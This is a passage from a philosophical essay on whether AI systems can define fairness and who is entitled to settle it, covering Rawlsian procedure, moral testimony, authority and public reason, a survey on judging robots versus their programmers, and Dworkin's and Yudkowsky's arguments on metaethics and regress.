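They illustrate how much the procedure matters with the example of a social media company deciding whether to censor "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Censoring the photograph gets a plus for protecting children, a minus for suppressing a historical document, and a neutral mark on whether it is in the public domain. Leaving it up gets a minus for child protection and a plus for each of the other two. If the company counts the pluses, leaving it up wins by two to one. If an option needs at least two pluses to be permissible,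 only leaving it up is permissible. But if a single minus is enough to veto an option, neither is permissible. The example concerns how to combine moral considerations, but much the same problem arises with people's votes.

Combining people's judgements may be unsuitable for some questions. Baum and Slavkovik imagine someone who considers nudity wrong and wants a phone that blocks nude pictures. A phone that followed the average view of all users would override this person on what is arguably their own business. Baum and Slavkovik want developers to state their moral assumptions openly so that others can challenge and revise them, but they do not conclude that developers should stop combining judgements.

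The objection refutes the claim that a machine can define fairness without moral input from people, but it does not show that the machine contributes nothing. The principle that fits the panel's verdicts may surprise even the people who chose the panel. Similarly, the people who write a parliament's voting rules make political choices that affect every later law, but they do not write the laws by doing so.

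A human philosopher who started from the same three shortlists would face the same tie. She could break it with her own moral judgement, and defenders of step 4 may say that this is what they meant by defining fairness. But Rawls trusts principles that fit the judgements of many competent people more than those that someone "might fashion out of his own head". In his procedure, her preference and the machine's would both be proposals for the judges to consider.

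### Judging once, in advance

Palm and Schwöbel (2021), in The Gradient's *Justitia ex Machina*, see an advantage in making the moral choices early. People often decide when they are tired or distracted, and irrelevant things influence them. Palm and Schwöbel cite research in which dice rolls affected decisions about the length of prison sentences, and a review of 20 studies in which simple statistical rules usually predicted clinical outcomes better than experts did. Nobody blames a driver who swerves to avoid a cat and kills two people, but people would be outraged if a self-driving car did the same, because its makers had time to think. Palm and Schwöbel conclude that people should do their careful moral thinking "once, while crafting the model", and let the model apply it.

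They propose that people still make the moral judgements and that machines only apply them, although their subtitle is *The Case for Automating Morals*. They do not expect one formula for fairness to work everywhere, so people would have to define it case by case. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito could accept nearly all of this.

The word "once" is the proposal's weak point, because people often find out what they think is fair only when they see a particular result, and Rawls's judges may revise their verdicts when they compare them with a principle. Some problems also appear only after a model is in use. Palm and Schwöbel themselves describe crime-prediction software that sends more police to a neighbourhood, where they discover more crime, which reinforces the software's prediction. Unlike a tired judge's unfair treatment of one defendant, a flaw in a model can affect everyone the model assesses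 until somebody corrects it.

### Taking a moral view on another's word

Suppose a system finds a principle that passes every test the managers can think of, but the managers do not understand why it is right. Philosophers discuss similar cases, usually with human advisers, as the problem of moral testimony. Most people will take a pharmacist's word about a dose, but it seems odder to say "eating meat is wrong; I can't see why, but a reliable friend told me so".

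Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys explanations of what might be wrong with relying on someone else's word about a moral question. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or nobody can pass it on simply by telling someone. Or perhaps people can acquire it this way but should instead try to understand the matter themselves, or should avoid relying on others because the habit damages their character. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* relates the emphasis on understanding to Kant's view that morality requires people to do their duty because it is their duty. A director who adopts a fair rule only because someone told her to may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

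*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony can provide at most knowledge, and that understanding is valuable in ways that knowledge alone is not. But it does not follow that relying on testimony is bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. The philosopher David Enoch defends deference by pointing to the risk to other people. Suppose the director is right about such questions seven times in ten and an adviser is right nine times in ten. If she insists on her own judgement, she accepts a 30% risk of treating 500 applicants unfairly when deferring would reduce it to 10%. The applicants would have good reason to prefer that she defer, even if her decision then had less moral worth.

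This defence of deference works only if the director has some idea how reliable the adviser is. People can test a thermometer against ice and boiling water and then trust it between those points. The director could check a machine's principle against the panel's verdicts, but she needs help with cases like the new shortlist, which have no verdict yet. She has the same problem with a human ethicist, although she may have watched the ethicist handle difficult cases for years.

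The director can question the adviser instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* defends a cooperative kind of testimony, through which a listener can gain understanding as well as information. Language models suit this in one respect, because they can answer follow-up questions for as long as anyone wants to ask them. The director might ask why equal shares of suited applicants could still be unfair. Suppose the answer is that the firm's suitability figures come from managers who have marked down group B. She can check the appraisal records, and if the answer is accurate, she can see for herself why it matters. She would then have her own reason to reject the suitability principle, even though the idea came from something that may not be a moral agent.

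A fluent explanation can also make the director feel that she understands when she doesn't. Hills's account of moral understanding suggests that she could check by taking another shortlist, with different numbers and a different history, and trying to work out what would be fair and why before asking the model again.

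## Who is entitled to settle what counts as fair

An economist on holiday in a small town notices that its taxes fall hardest on its poorest households. She studies the public accounts for a week and drafts new tax rules, which the residents later admit are fairer than their own. She then sends everyone a tax bill based on her rules, but nobody owes her anything. If the town council adopts her draft unchanged, the residents will owe those sums to the town. Her rules were just as fair before the council adopted them, but she had no right to impose them.

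If step 2 of the argument is about entitlement, a machine is in the same position as the economist. It might define fairness better than anyone at the firm and still have no right to settle the matter for 500 applicants. But the economist is a moral agent, so something other than a lack of moral agency must explain why she has no such right. A defender of step 2 therefore has to say what gives people the right to settle such questions, and why a machine could never have it.

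### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority over people who could reasonably doubt their expertise. He dismisses some objections, such as those from people who believe that their race should rule the others. But he argues that even if the Pope had a direct line to God, that would not justify forcing atheists to follow Catholic doctrine.

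The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", when true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund does not rely on numbers alone, however. He thinks a procedure needs some tendency to reach good decisions before it can bind anyone. Nobody would accept laws made by coin toss, even though it gives nobody more influence than anyone else. Estlund's model is the jury. A jailer should respect a properly reached verdict even if it is mistaken, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the guilty. A vigilante still has no right to punish anyone, even if he correctly identifies the guilty.

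On Estlund's view, a machine that reasoned well about fairness could improve a procedure for choosing a definition, but its skill would not give it authority over the procedure. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz ties authority more closely to ability. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, explains his account by distinguishing theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, from practical ones, which give them reasons to act. Roughly, Raz thinks someone has practical authority over you if you would better comply with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. Moral agency is not part of this condition, so a machine that was right about fairness more often than the director might meet it.

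Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* describes a further condition in Raz's account, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. That is hard when there is no agreed list of correct answers about fairness. Even if the director should follow the machine, Raz's test would have to be met separately for the applicants, who have to live with the result. An applicant who gains nothing by accepting the machine's rule might reasonably say that it has no authority over her.

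### A way to object

One argument for why humans are entitled to define fairness is that the people affected by a definition must have some say in it. In *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) argue that a machine learning system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness for the setting and give affected people a way to assent or dissent. This could be a procedure for challenging results, or ongoing work with a community to settle disputes.

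Skirpan and Gorelick's example is software that predicts mental health from social media posts. Researchers had published peer-reviewed work of this kind, and their colleagues seemed to find it acceptable. Users reacted very differently when they learned that Facebook was classifying teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless". A fairness metric could have shown whether the classifier was equally accurate for boys and girls, but not whether anyone should build such a classifier, which is the question Skirpan and Gorelick think researchers neglect. They also point out that some objectives are much more disputed than others. Hardly anyone objects to finding tumours in scans as accurately as possible, but many people object to predicting which convicts will offend again.

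Their proposal makes having a say part of the definition of fairness, which seems wrong. The economist's tax rules may be fair even though no resident had a say in them, and a community can agree to something unfair. The proposal is more convincing as a condition on who may impose a definition. Even then, a way to object is of little use if objections never change anything.

The engineers and vendors who choose fairness metrics today have no authorisation from the people affected either. Skirpan and Gorelick complain that "any engineer with a data set" can build a notion of fairness into a system without consulting anyone. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, extends the complaint to companies that write the guardrails and "constitutions" governing what their AI models will say to people all over the world. This does not give machines any authority, because one unauthorised choice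 does not license another, but it does show that giving the choice to an engineer instead of a machine would not be enough to make it legitimate.

Abiri doubts that companies can solve this problem alone. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court would. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that the people subject to a power believe it is rightful. This belief helps predict whether people will resist, but it does not establish whether resistance is justified, since people have accepted unjust rulers and rejected decent ones.

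The firm's director is in a stronger position than Meta. The owners appointed her, and the law leaves employers considerable freedom in choosing staff. But the applicants did not appoint her, and many cannot limit their applications to firms whose hiring rules they like. She has a right to choose a rule, but she owes the applicants some justification for it.

### Reasons that others could accept

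*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) considers a bank whose software rejects a loan application. The applicant demands a justification, and the bank explains how the system works and why it is suitable. If she finds the explanation inadequate, somebody's standards have to prevail. Accountability becomes a "rubber stamp" if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone with unusual views can block even the most careful lending.

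Binns's solution is public reason, the principle that people who impose rules on others must be able to justify them on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. The principle applies to complaints as well as rules. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a letting agency removes that bias from its software. A tenant who loses the old advantage cannot reasonably object, because not everyone could accept belonging to a religion as a reason for better housing.

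Under public reason, the director could not defend a metric by quoting scripture or saying that she prefers people like herself. Public reason would probably not help her choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates, since reasonable people can see the case for each. It also allows a definition drafted by a machine, provided the firm can give the applicants acceptable reasons for using it. But Binns suggests that a justification may fail by default if the firm can say only that a neural network produced the result.

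Benton (2022), in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, replies that the shared principles may themselves be unjust. A norm can be discriminatory even if everybody accepts it, and the norms people take for granted are the hardest to notice. For example, many employers once dismissed women when they married, and much of the public thought this was proper. Software that followed the consensus of the time would have done the same. Benton therefore wants each generation to audit the moral assumptions on which public reason relies, and adds that the method can work only in societies that already accept liberal values such as freedom of conscience.

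Benton's example is less persuasive. In it, someone posts that Allah is the only God and all other gods are false, and Benton worries that a platform might remove the post for conflicting with liberty of conscience. But a person can think every other religion false and still oppose forcing anyone to convert, so the post need not conflict with that liberty. The general point still holds. Agreement is evidence that people will accept a definition of fairness, and weaker evidence that the definition is right. Benton does not explain how the audit would work, and the auditors would bring their own moral assumptions.

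Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, apply public reason to the critics of algorithms. They argue that calling an algorithm biased usually amounts to demanding that someone fix it, stop using it or compensate its victims. In their view, when regulators, institutions or activists make such a demand, it must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. A rejection counts as reasonable only if the disagreement would persist among people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality.

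Muralidharan and colleagues illustrate this with software that detects a serious eye disease in people with diabetes. Trained staff detect 90% of cases, while the software detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Egalitarians will find at least one thing wrong with the software, because it creates an inequality. People who think justice requires only good enough care for everyone may find nothing wrong, since both groups are better off than before. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that nobody should publicly accuse the software of bias. If it detected only 89% of cases in the first group, those patients would get worse care than the staff already provide, and every reasonable theory of justice would condemn using it on them.

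On this view, the least demanding reasonable theory wins whenever reasonable theories conflict, which gives a large advantage to whoever is already using the software. Binns expects the bank to justify itself to the applicant, while Muralidharan and colleagues put the burden on the critic, who must answer to the bank. Both could be right if the burden falls on whoever is exercising power, so that a regulator must justify its demands to the bank and the bank its software to borrowers. But Muralidharan and colleagues also place the burden on activists, who usually have much less power than a bank. The result is awkward for the firm, because it might be unable to prove, by standards everyone must accept, that its metric is fair, just as an applicant might be unable to prove that the metric is biased.

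### Someone to answer for the choice

Binns defines accountability as a duty to justify one's conduct, and the prospect of a sanction if the justification is inadequate. A language model can write a justification, but it is much less clear that anyone could sanction it, for the reason Véliz gave about locking up robots. Developers can retrain a model after a bad decision, but mechanics also repair lifts after accidents without holding the lifts to account. If whoever settles what is fair must be accountable for it, current machines seem disqualified.

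This ground is the closest to moral agency, but it does not require the moral agent to write the definition. Drivers ought to obey a traffic light, though nobody can hold it responsible for anything. Its authority comes from the council that installed it, which answers for a badly timed signal. Authority can pass between people in a similar way. As Estlund notes, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than the doctor's skill, and the patient can withdraw that consent. The director could likewise let a machine choose between metrics, provided she answers for its choice and can overrule it.

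The director cannot delegate more authority than she has, so decisions a machine made for her would have to be justified to the applicants just as her own would. She must also be able to take the authority back in practice. If the firm has dismissed everyone who understood its hiring policy, she may be able to switch off the software but have no other way to fill a vacancy.

Laws on automated decisions roughly follow this pattern. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner", and it lets people ask about the logic behind automated decisions concerning them. Bygrave (2025), in *Fairness as crowd-pleaser*, observes that the operative provisions of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act leave out the word "fairness" and refer instead to matters such as "fundamental rights and freedoms", although the expert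 guidelines on which the Act drew made fairness one of four basic principles. Bygrave suspects that the vagueness of "fairness" helps it win broad support but makes it a poor guide for anyone who has to comply. The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, including software that filters job applications, but those rules do not apply yet.

In the United States, a 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to consult the public about AI that affects people's rights, and to offer human review and remedies to people harmed by its decisions. In April 2025 the Office replaced it with M-25-21, which kept requirements for human oversight and appeals for high-impact uses. None of these rules prescribes a fairness metric or requires a human to devise one. They place duties on the organisations that build or use a system, so a firm could adopt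 a machine's definition of fairness but would remain responsible for it.

### Judging the act and judging the programming

Whether people care who is behind a machine's decision is partly an empirical question. Chen and Xie (2026) tested it in *The Alignment Target Problem*, surveying 1,002 American adults in August 2025 about a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway train carrying four miners will crash and kill them unless someone at the scene diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions of the scenario and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

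| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Diverting should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, with a mention that company engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the robot much as they judged the repairman. But mentioning the engineers made them less willing to approve of the robot diverting the train, and on both questions this drop is unlikely to be due to chance. They were also clearly less likely to say that the engineers should program the robot to divert the train than that the robot should divert it. The comparisons with the repairman are less certain. For example, the 7.8-percentage-point gap between him and the engineers on what should happen narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

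Every robot has programmers, so the second and third versions could describe the same machine. Participants apparently did not think much about the programmers until somebody mentioned them. This partly supports Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito's complaint that developers and owners can use their technology to avoid responsibility.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the stricter judgements. People may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort participants' written reasons. The objection that robots lack moral agency appeared in 7.6% of answers about the robot and 12.4% when the engineers were mentioned. So some people raised the idea behind step 2 unprompted, but most reasoned about the number of lives saved.

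The study concerned killing, not fairness, and nobody asked the participants who had a right to decide. The first explanation is the most relevant to the firm. A fairness metric is a standing policy that will apply to all 500 applicants and to everyone who applies next year. If Chen and Xie are right, people may hold whoever adopts it to a stricter standard than a recruiter who makes one difficult decision.

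### Treating people as free

Schultz's *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?* (Prindle Institute, 2026) gives a reason to exclude machines that does not depend on who will take the blame. It starts from Rawls's later view that a fair society is one of free and equal persons. Treating people as free means treating them as able to form and pursue their own idea of a good life, and as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning roughly that their claims count because they are the ones making them. Algorithms have no minds, so they cannot think of anyone as free. Schultz adds that predicting people's behaviour is incompatible with treating them as free. If a court denies bail because a program puts the chance of flight at 75%, it is hard to see how the decision took the defendant's freedom into account.

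The point about prediction seems too strong. Judges estimated the risk of flight long before they had software, and someone who predicts that a friend will keep a promise does not deny that the friend is free. The bail case is disturbing because the defendant may have no chance to answer. A court could use the prediction and still give her that chance, for instance by letting her explain that she missed an earlier hearing because she was in hospital.

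The point about minds is better, but it may apply to the wrong thing. A constitution has no mind either, yet it can treat people as free by guaranteeing them a hearing and a vote. If a machine drafted a hiring policy that gave every rejected applicant reasons and a right of appeal, the policy would treat applicants as free more than a human manager's secret preferences would. Schultz's argument is stronger against letting a machine make the final decision about a particular person than against letting one propose a definition that people then apply. Rawls also meant his principles for society's basic institutions, such as its courts and economic system, and they may not apply directly to one firm's shortlist.

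A more radical reply is that a machine could become a person in Rawls's sense. Rawls bases personhood on two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that neither power requires sentience. The sense of justice is the harder case, because Rawls wants citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think he was worried about people who cooperate only while it suits them. On this reading, having a sense of justice means keeping to the principles even when one would gain by breaking them. Researchers could test this in a machine by simulating votes in which it is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and checking whether its conduct changes.

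Reliability may not be enough for a sense of justice, though. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a machine's commitment could be made reliable by several mechanisms, including software that intercepts unjust actions before the machine can carry them out. But a prisoner in a locked cell also reliably refrains from burglary, and that does not show that he has a sense of justice. A disposition that came from the machine's own reasoning would be a better candidate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any current system has the two powers, or that future ones will acquire them unless developers try to build them in.

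If developers created a machine that was a moral agent, this new person would have claims of its own and could reasonably expect a hearing when others discuss what is fair. Moral agency may be necessary for having a voice of one's own in such decisions, but it does not give anyone the right to settle them for everyone else, any more than being an economist gives someone the right to tax a town.

### When people ratify a machine's draft

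The council in the example turned the economist's draft into law by adopting it. A firm could likewise have a machine propose a definition of fairness, which people with the authority to do so would accept, amend or reject. This would satisfy most of the grounds for human entitlement, since applicants can object, the firm can give reasons, and someone is accountable for the result.

It fails if ratification becomes a formality. Schultz makes this point about individual decisions, arguing that if an official's only reason is the algorithm's output, the official's presence is "merely performative" and the court might as well let the machine announce the result. Suppose the firm's hiring committee receives a forty-page policy from a language model and approves it in ten minutes. The record will show a human decision, but an applicant who asks why the committee preferred equal error rates will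 learn only that the model recommended them.

The firm could not learn much from the committee's voting record, because a committee that has approved every draft for three years may be careless or may have received good drafts. To find out which, the firm could ask for two drafts based on different conceptions of fairness, so that the committee has to choose between them and explain its choice to the applicants' representatives. It could also occasionally include a draft with a serious flaw, such as a rule that treats the biased appraisal scores as accurate, and see whether anyone notices.

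## Whether a system that cannot do ethics can do metaethics

Suppose the hiring committee has two drafts, one based on equal selection rates and the other on equal error rates. A member asks whether there is any fact about which draft is fairer, or whether the committee is only finding out what its members like. A colleague suggests asking the language model that question too. According to step 5 of the argument, the model could not answer it, because a system that cannot do ethics cannot do metaethics.

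The question of which draft is fairer is about what fairness demands, so it belongs to normative ethics, while the question of whether there is any fact about what fairness demands belongs to metaethics. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito mix these questions when they ask whether fairness can "be identified objectively" or is "profoundly contextual". Both could be true, because what is fair could differ between hospitals and banks and still be a matter of fact in each. Their example of philosophical work on such questions is Rawls's theory of justice, which is normative ethics because it is mostly an account of what fair institutions would be like.

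Defining fairness, in the sense that matters to the firm, is therefore not metaethics. Step 6 adds a claim that step 5 has to support. If "cannot do ethics" means having no right to settle moral questions for others, step 5 is plainly false. The economist who had no right to tax the town could still write a good paper on the meaning of "ought", and her paper would not oblige anyone to do anything. So step 5 is worth discussing only as a claim about ability.

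### Studying morality from outside

Metaethics is traditionally a non-moral discipline that examines moral judgements from outside ethics (Tiefensee, 2014, *Expressivism, Anti-Archimedeanism and Supervenience*). On this view it resembles the study of religion, where an atheist can explain what believers mean by "grace", whether their claims could be true and how they think they know. Similarly, J. L. Mackie was one of the most influential metaethicists of the twentieth century, although he held that every claim that something is right or wrong is false.

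Mackie's example shows that a person can do metaethics without believing any moral claim, but not that someone with no moral ability could do it, because Mackie knew how people use words like "unfair". Someone who didn't know this would struggle to test even a bad theory, such as the theory that "unfair" means "illegal". To reject it, they would have to notice that people call some legal practices unfair and some illegal ones fair.

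A language model has learned a lot about how people use moral words, and even Semler, who denies that current models are moral agents, grants that they can tell breaches of morality from breaches of convention. Other parts of metaethics depend mainly on logic. For instance, a model can test an expressivist's answer to the Frege–Geach problem by checking whether it makes the right arguments valid, which doesn't require deciding how people should treat each other.

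A system that has never felt anything might be at a disadvantage on some questions, such as whether guilt involves a belief. It would be rather like a researcher born blind who studies colour vision. She would have to rely on other people's reports, but she could still discover that a theory of colour was inconsistent.

### Dworkin's objection

Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, denies that anyone can judge morality from outside it. He calls a theory "Archimedean" if it claims to judge a whole body of belief from premises that don't depend on it, after Archimedes, who supposedly said he could move the Earth if he had a place to stand. Dworkin accepts that people can be sceptical about parts of morality, but he thinks their scepticism relies on other parts. For example, some people conclude that morality is empty because everything we do has earlier causes. They usually assume that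 it is unfair to blame people for what they could not help, which is a moral claim.

Archimedean sceptics say that they need no moral premises, which is why Otsuka (1996), commenting on Dworkin's essay, calls their challenges "external". They might argue that the universe contains no moral properties for moral beliefs to match. They also say that they take no side in moral disputes, so they can condemn genocide as strongly as anyone and deny only that its wrongness is part of reality.

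Dworkin replies that they do take sides. He imagines an argument about aborting a fetus diagnosed with a serious abnormality. One person thinks abortion is forbidden, another thinks it is mandatory, and a third thinks it is permissible but not mandatory. A fourth says they are all wrong, because moral judgements cannot be true or false. The fourth view has the same practical implications as the third, since on either view nobody has moral grounds for demanding or opposing the abortion. Similarly, a committee member who says that neither draft is really fairer, because nothing is really fair, would leave the director as free to choose the cheaper one as a member who considers both drafts fair.

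Dworkin also asks what the sceptic is denying. Someone who calls a shortlist unfair might add that it is *really* unfair, and would be even if nobody thought so. If this addition only repeats and elaborates the moral claim, a sceptic who denies it is disagreeing about morality. If the addition means something else, the sceptic has to explain what it means.

Nick Zangwill, another commentator, objected that even if people can read such additions as moral claims, it does not follow that they must. Dworkin (1997) agreed, but answered that he had considered every other reading he could find and that it was now up to his opponents to propose a new one. His answer does not prove that no such reading exists.

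Simon Blackburn's reply was more ambitious. Blackburn thinks that moral judgements project people's attitudes onto the world, but that people who accept this can still say everything they said before, including that genocide would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. He thinks this explains moral judgement without changing morality. Dworkin answered that someone who agrees with everything a moralist says has nothing left to deny. That doesn't seem to follow, because two accountants can agree on every sum and still disagree about what numbers are. Dworkin would ask what their disagreement amounts to, and he is unimpressed by the common answer that it concerns whether facts of the relevant kind cause our beliefs. He jokes that moral facts could do this only if there were moral particles, or "morons", whose existence is hardly worth refuting.

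Blackburn and Dworkin agree more than this exchange suggests. Paul Bloomfield points out in *Archimedeanism and Why Metaethics Matters* that both regard metaethics as part of normative ethics, despite their heated disagreements about the foundations of ethics.

Dworkin's argument is most convincing about claims that affect what people may do, such as the claim that no metric is really fairer than another. It is less convincing about the rest of metaethics. Whether "unfair" means the same after "if" as it does in an accusation is a question about language, and answering it doesn't support either draft. One could also accept Dworkin's own account of moral motivation without taking a side on any moral issue. He proposes that we can make the best sense of someone's behaviour by attributing a moral conviction to them only if they respond to that conviction, or if some psychological incapacity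 explains why they don't.

### What follows for step 5

If Dworkin is right about all of metaethics, step 5 is true, but only because metaethics is part of ethics. A machine's ability to answer the committee member's question would then depend on whether it can reason about morality, which steps 2 and 3 have not settled. By the same reasoning, a system that found a real flaw in an argument for moral scepticism would have done some ethics. Defenders of step 5 could answer that finding a flaw is not making a moral decision. That is true, but then doing metaethics does not always require making moral decisions.

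Perhaps ethics depends on metaethics more than the reverse. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, Railton, a philosopher, argues that ethics for AI cannot simply sample opinion, because people use morality to criticise opinions. A decent ethics for AI must therefore allow for correction. Deciding what would count as a correction means asking how anyone could justify a moral claim, which is a metaethical question. Frank and Klincewicz similarly call metaethics an "Archimedean fulcrum" for engineers, borrowing the image that Dworkin uses for the position he attacks.

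Some people hope to leave the metaethics to the machine. The forum post *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* considers an AI that reliably does what its user intends, and a user who tells it to pursue "ethical goodness". The post imagines Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, agreeing that this phrase could include important parts of metaethics he is not yet aware of. Any clearly wrong choice would also be clearly wrong to a well-meaning user, so the AI should not make it. This offers some protection against disasters, but it would not help the committee much, because neither of its drafts is clearly wrong. The proposal also assumes that a machine can do metaethics, which step 6 denies.

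### One inference and no endless series

Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito say that philosophers would call the machine's predicament a vicious regress. A regress is a series in which each item leads to another of the same kind, and many are harmless. If a shortlist is unfair, then it is true that it is unfair, and true that this is true, and so on without end. We can know that the shortlist is unfair without working through the series, because each new truth depends on the one before it.

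In a vicious regress, each item depends on the one *after* it. Suppose you ask a friend for £100. She has no money but promises to borrow it from her brother, who has none either and will borrow it from a colleague, and so on. If everyone in the series has to borrow the money before lending it, you will never get it, however long the series is.

The 2023 paper argues only that if AI cannot do ethics, it probably cannot do metaethics, which does not create a regress. A regress would need a third level, then a fourth, and some reason why nobody can settle anything at one level before settling the next. The paper infers a difficulty in metaethics from a difficulty in ethics, whereas in a vicious regress of this kind the difficulty at each level would come from the level above.

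Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito may have had a circularity in mind. Developers need a definition of fairness to educate a system, but the system cannot supply that definition until it has been educated. People can break this circle because they already have views about fairness. They were educated by earlier generations, but this series does not need a first teacher, because it presumably goes back to ancestors who had no morality, and moral abilities could develop gradually.

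The worry is better stated as a problem of justification or of authority. People choose a definition of fairness by some standard, and then need a further standard to justify the first. They also need someone's authorisation to choose the definition, and whoever gives it needs authorisation too.

### Three metrics and three rules

Suppose the committee considers three metrics and the firm drafts a shortlist for each. For each draft, someone then asks every applicant it would reject whether they feel wronged. Half of those who feel wronged in group A would complain, but only one in ten in group B would, because few of them expect the firm to listen.

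| Metric | Feel wronged in A | Feel wronged in B | Total who feel wronged | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 24 | 10 | 34 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Equal error rates | 18 | 20 | 38 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Predictive parity | 8 | 40 | 48 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

A manager proposes adopting whichever metric draws the fewest complaints. This neutral-sounding rule selects predictive parity. More people feel wronged under that metric than under the others, but 40 of them belong to the group that seldom complains. Another member wants to minimise the number of people who feel wronged, and so prefers equal selection rates. A third wants to protect whichever group does worse, and so prefers equal error rates, under which 20 people in the worse-off group feel wronged, compared with 24 under equal selection rates and 40 under predictive parity.

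The committee now needs a way to choose between the rules. Each rule does best by its own test, so passing that test is no reason to prefer it. If people object to a rule only because of the metric it selects, the manager's rule draws the fewest complaints, with 8 compared with 13 and 11 for the others. Minimising the number who feel wronged leads to 34 such people, compared with 38 and 48 under the other rules. Protecting the worse-off group leads to a figure of 20, compared with 24 and 40.

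The committee could look for a fourth standard, but someone could ask for a justification of that too. Ancient sceptics pointed out that a chain of reasons has to go on for ever, go in a circle, or stop at something nobody has given a reason for. A committee of philosophers faces the same problem as a machine, so the problem does not support step 4 or step 6.

### Three people and a pie

Averaging people's views does not avoid the problem either. In *The Bedrock of Fairness*, a dialogue on the internet forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines three strangers who find a pie in a forest. Yancy thinks each person should fairly get a third. Zaire, who is hungry, thinks a fair division gives Zaire half and the others a quarter each. Xannon agrees with Yancy about the pie, but wants to settle the dispute fairly too, by giving everyone's view equal weight. Zaire would then get (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3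 = 7/18, slightly more than a third.

Zaire objects to the equal weights, claiming to have a theory a hundred times as good as the others'. If that theory had a hundred times the weight, Zaire would get about 49.7% of the pie. So the three would need a fair way to set the weights before they could fairly combine their views. One of Yudkowsky's readers noticed that averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Zaire claimed the whole pie, the equal-weight average would give Zaire (1 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 5/9, more than the half Zaire originally wanted.

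Yancy wants to prevent the series from starting, and argues that an equal division is fair whether or not everyone accepts that it is. Xannon asks where fairness could be if not in people's minds. Yancy answers with the example of a society that treats women as farm animals, where it has never occurred to anyone that things could be different. If fairness existed only in people's minds, that society would be fair until someone first thought otherwise. Whether fairness depends on what people think is a metaethical question, but Yancy's best argument about it is a moral example. This is some evidence for Dworkin's view, at least on this question.

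Equal division is not quite as basic as Yancy wants it to be. Another reader asked what would be fair if all three people had been poisoned and one person would have to eat the whole pie to be cured. Dividing it equally would kill everyone. They could draw lots, which would keep a kind of equality, but only if somebody realised that equal chances now mattered more than equal slices.

### Fair according to someone

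In a later essay about the pie, Yudkowsky argued that "fair" here refers to a procedure, dividing by the number of people, much as "prime" refers to a property of numbers. His readers disagreed about whether "fair" is always short for "fair according to someone".

One reader compared fairness with beauty, arguing that people differ about both, so a statement about either is incomplete until it says whose standard it uses. Yancy and Zaire each have a concept that could be defined precisely, but calling Yancy's concept "fairness" gives Zaire no reason to adopt it. Another reader answered that disagreement does not make a subject relative, since people also disagree about whether the Earth is more than 6,000 years old. On this view, finding out what someone *calls* fair tells us only how they use the word. If every term needed an "according to", even addition would need one, and the demand for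 further qualification would never end.

The regress is avoidable, because "Zaire thinks this is fair" can be an ordinary fact about Zaire, with no need to add according to whom Zaire thinks it. But that fact is about Zaire's opinion, not about whether this is fair. A system could predict perfectly what each applicant would call fair and still not answer the committee's original question, because the applicants disagree.

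The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta thinks that which ethical concepts to use for AI is a matter of choice. *Metaethics and the Conceptual Ethics of Normativity* helps to classify this view by distinguishing metaethics from the conceptual ethics of normativity, which asks whether the moral words and concepts people currently use are defective and which ones they should use instead. On a view like Dasgupta's, the committee would be wrong to expect that enough study of fairness will reveal which concept the firm must build into its software.

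There would then be no right concept for a machine to fail to discover. A machine could invent concepts and work out what would happen if people adopted them, but somebody would still have to choose one, and having a choice does not make every option equally good. If a member says that the firm *should* use a concept of fairness that takes past discrimination into account, a critic can ask which concept of "should" this is and why anyone should use that one, which restarts the regress of justification with concepts instead of rules.

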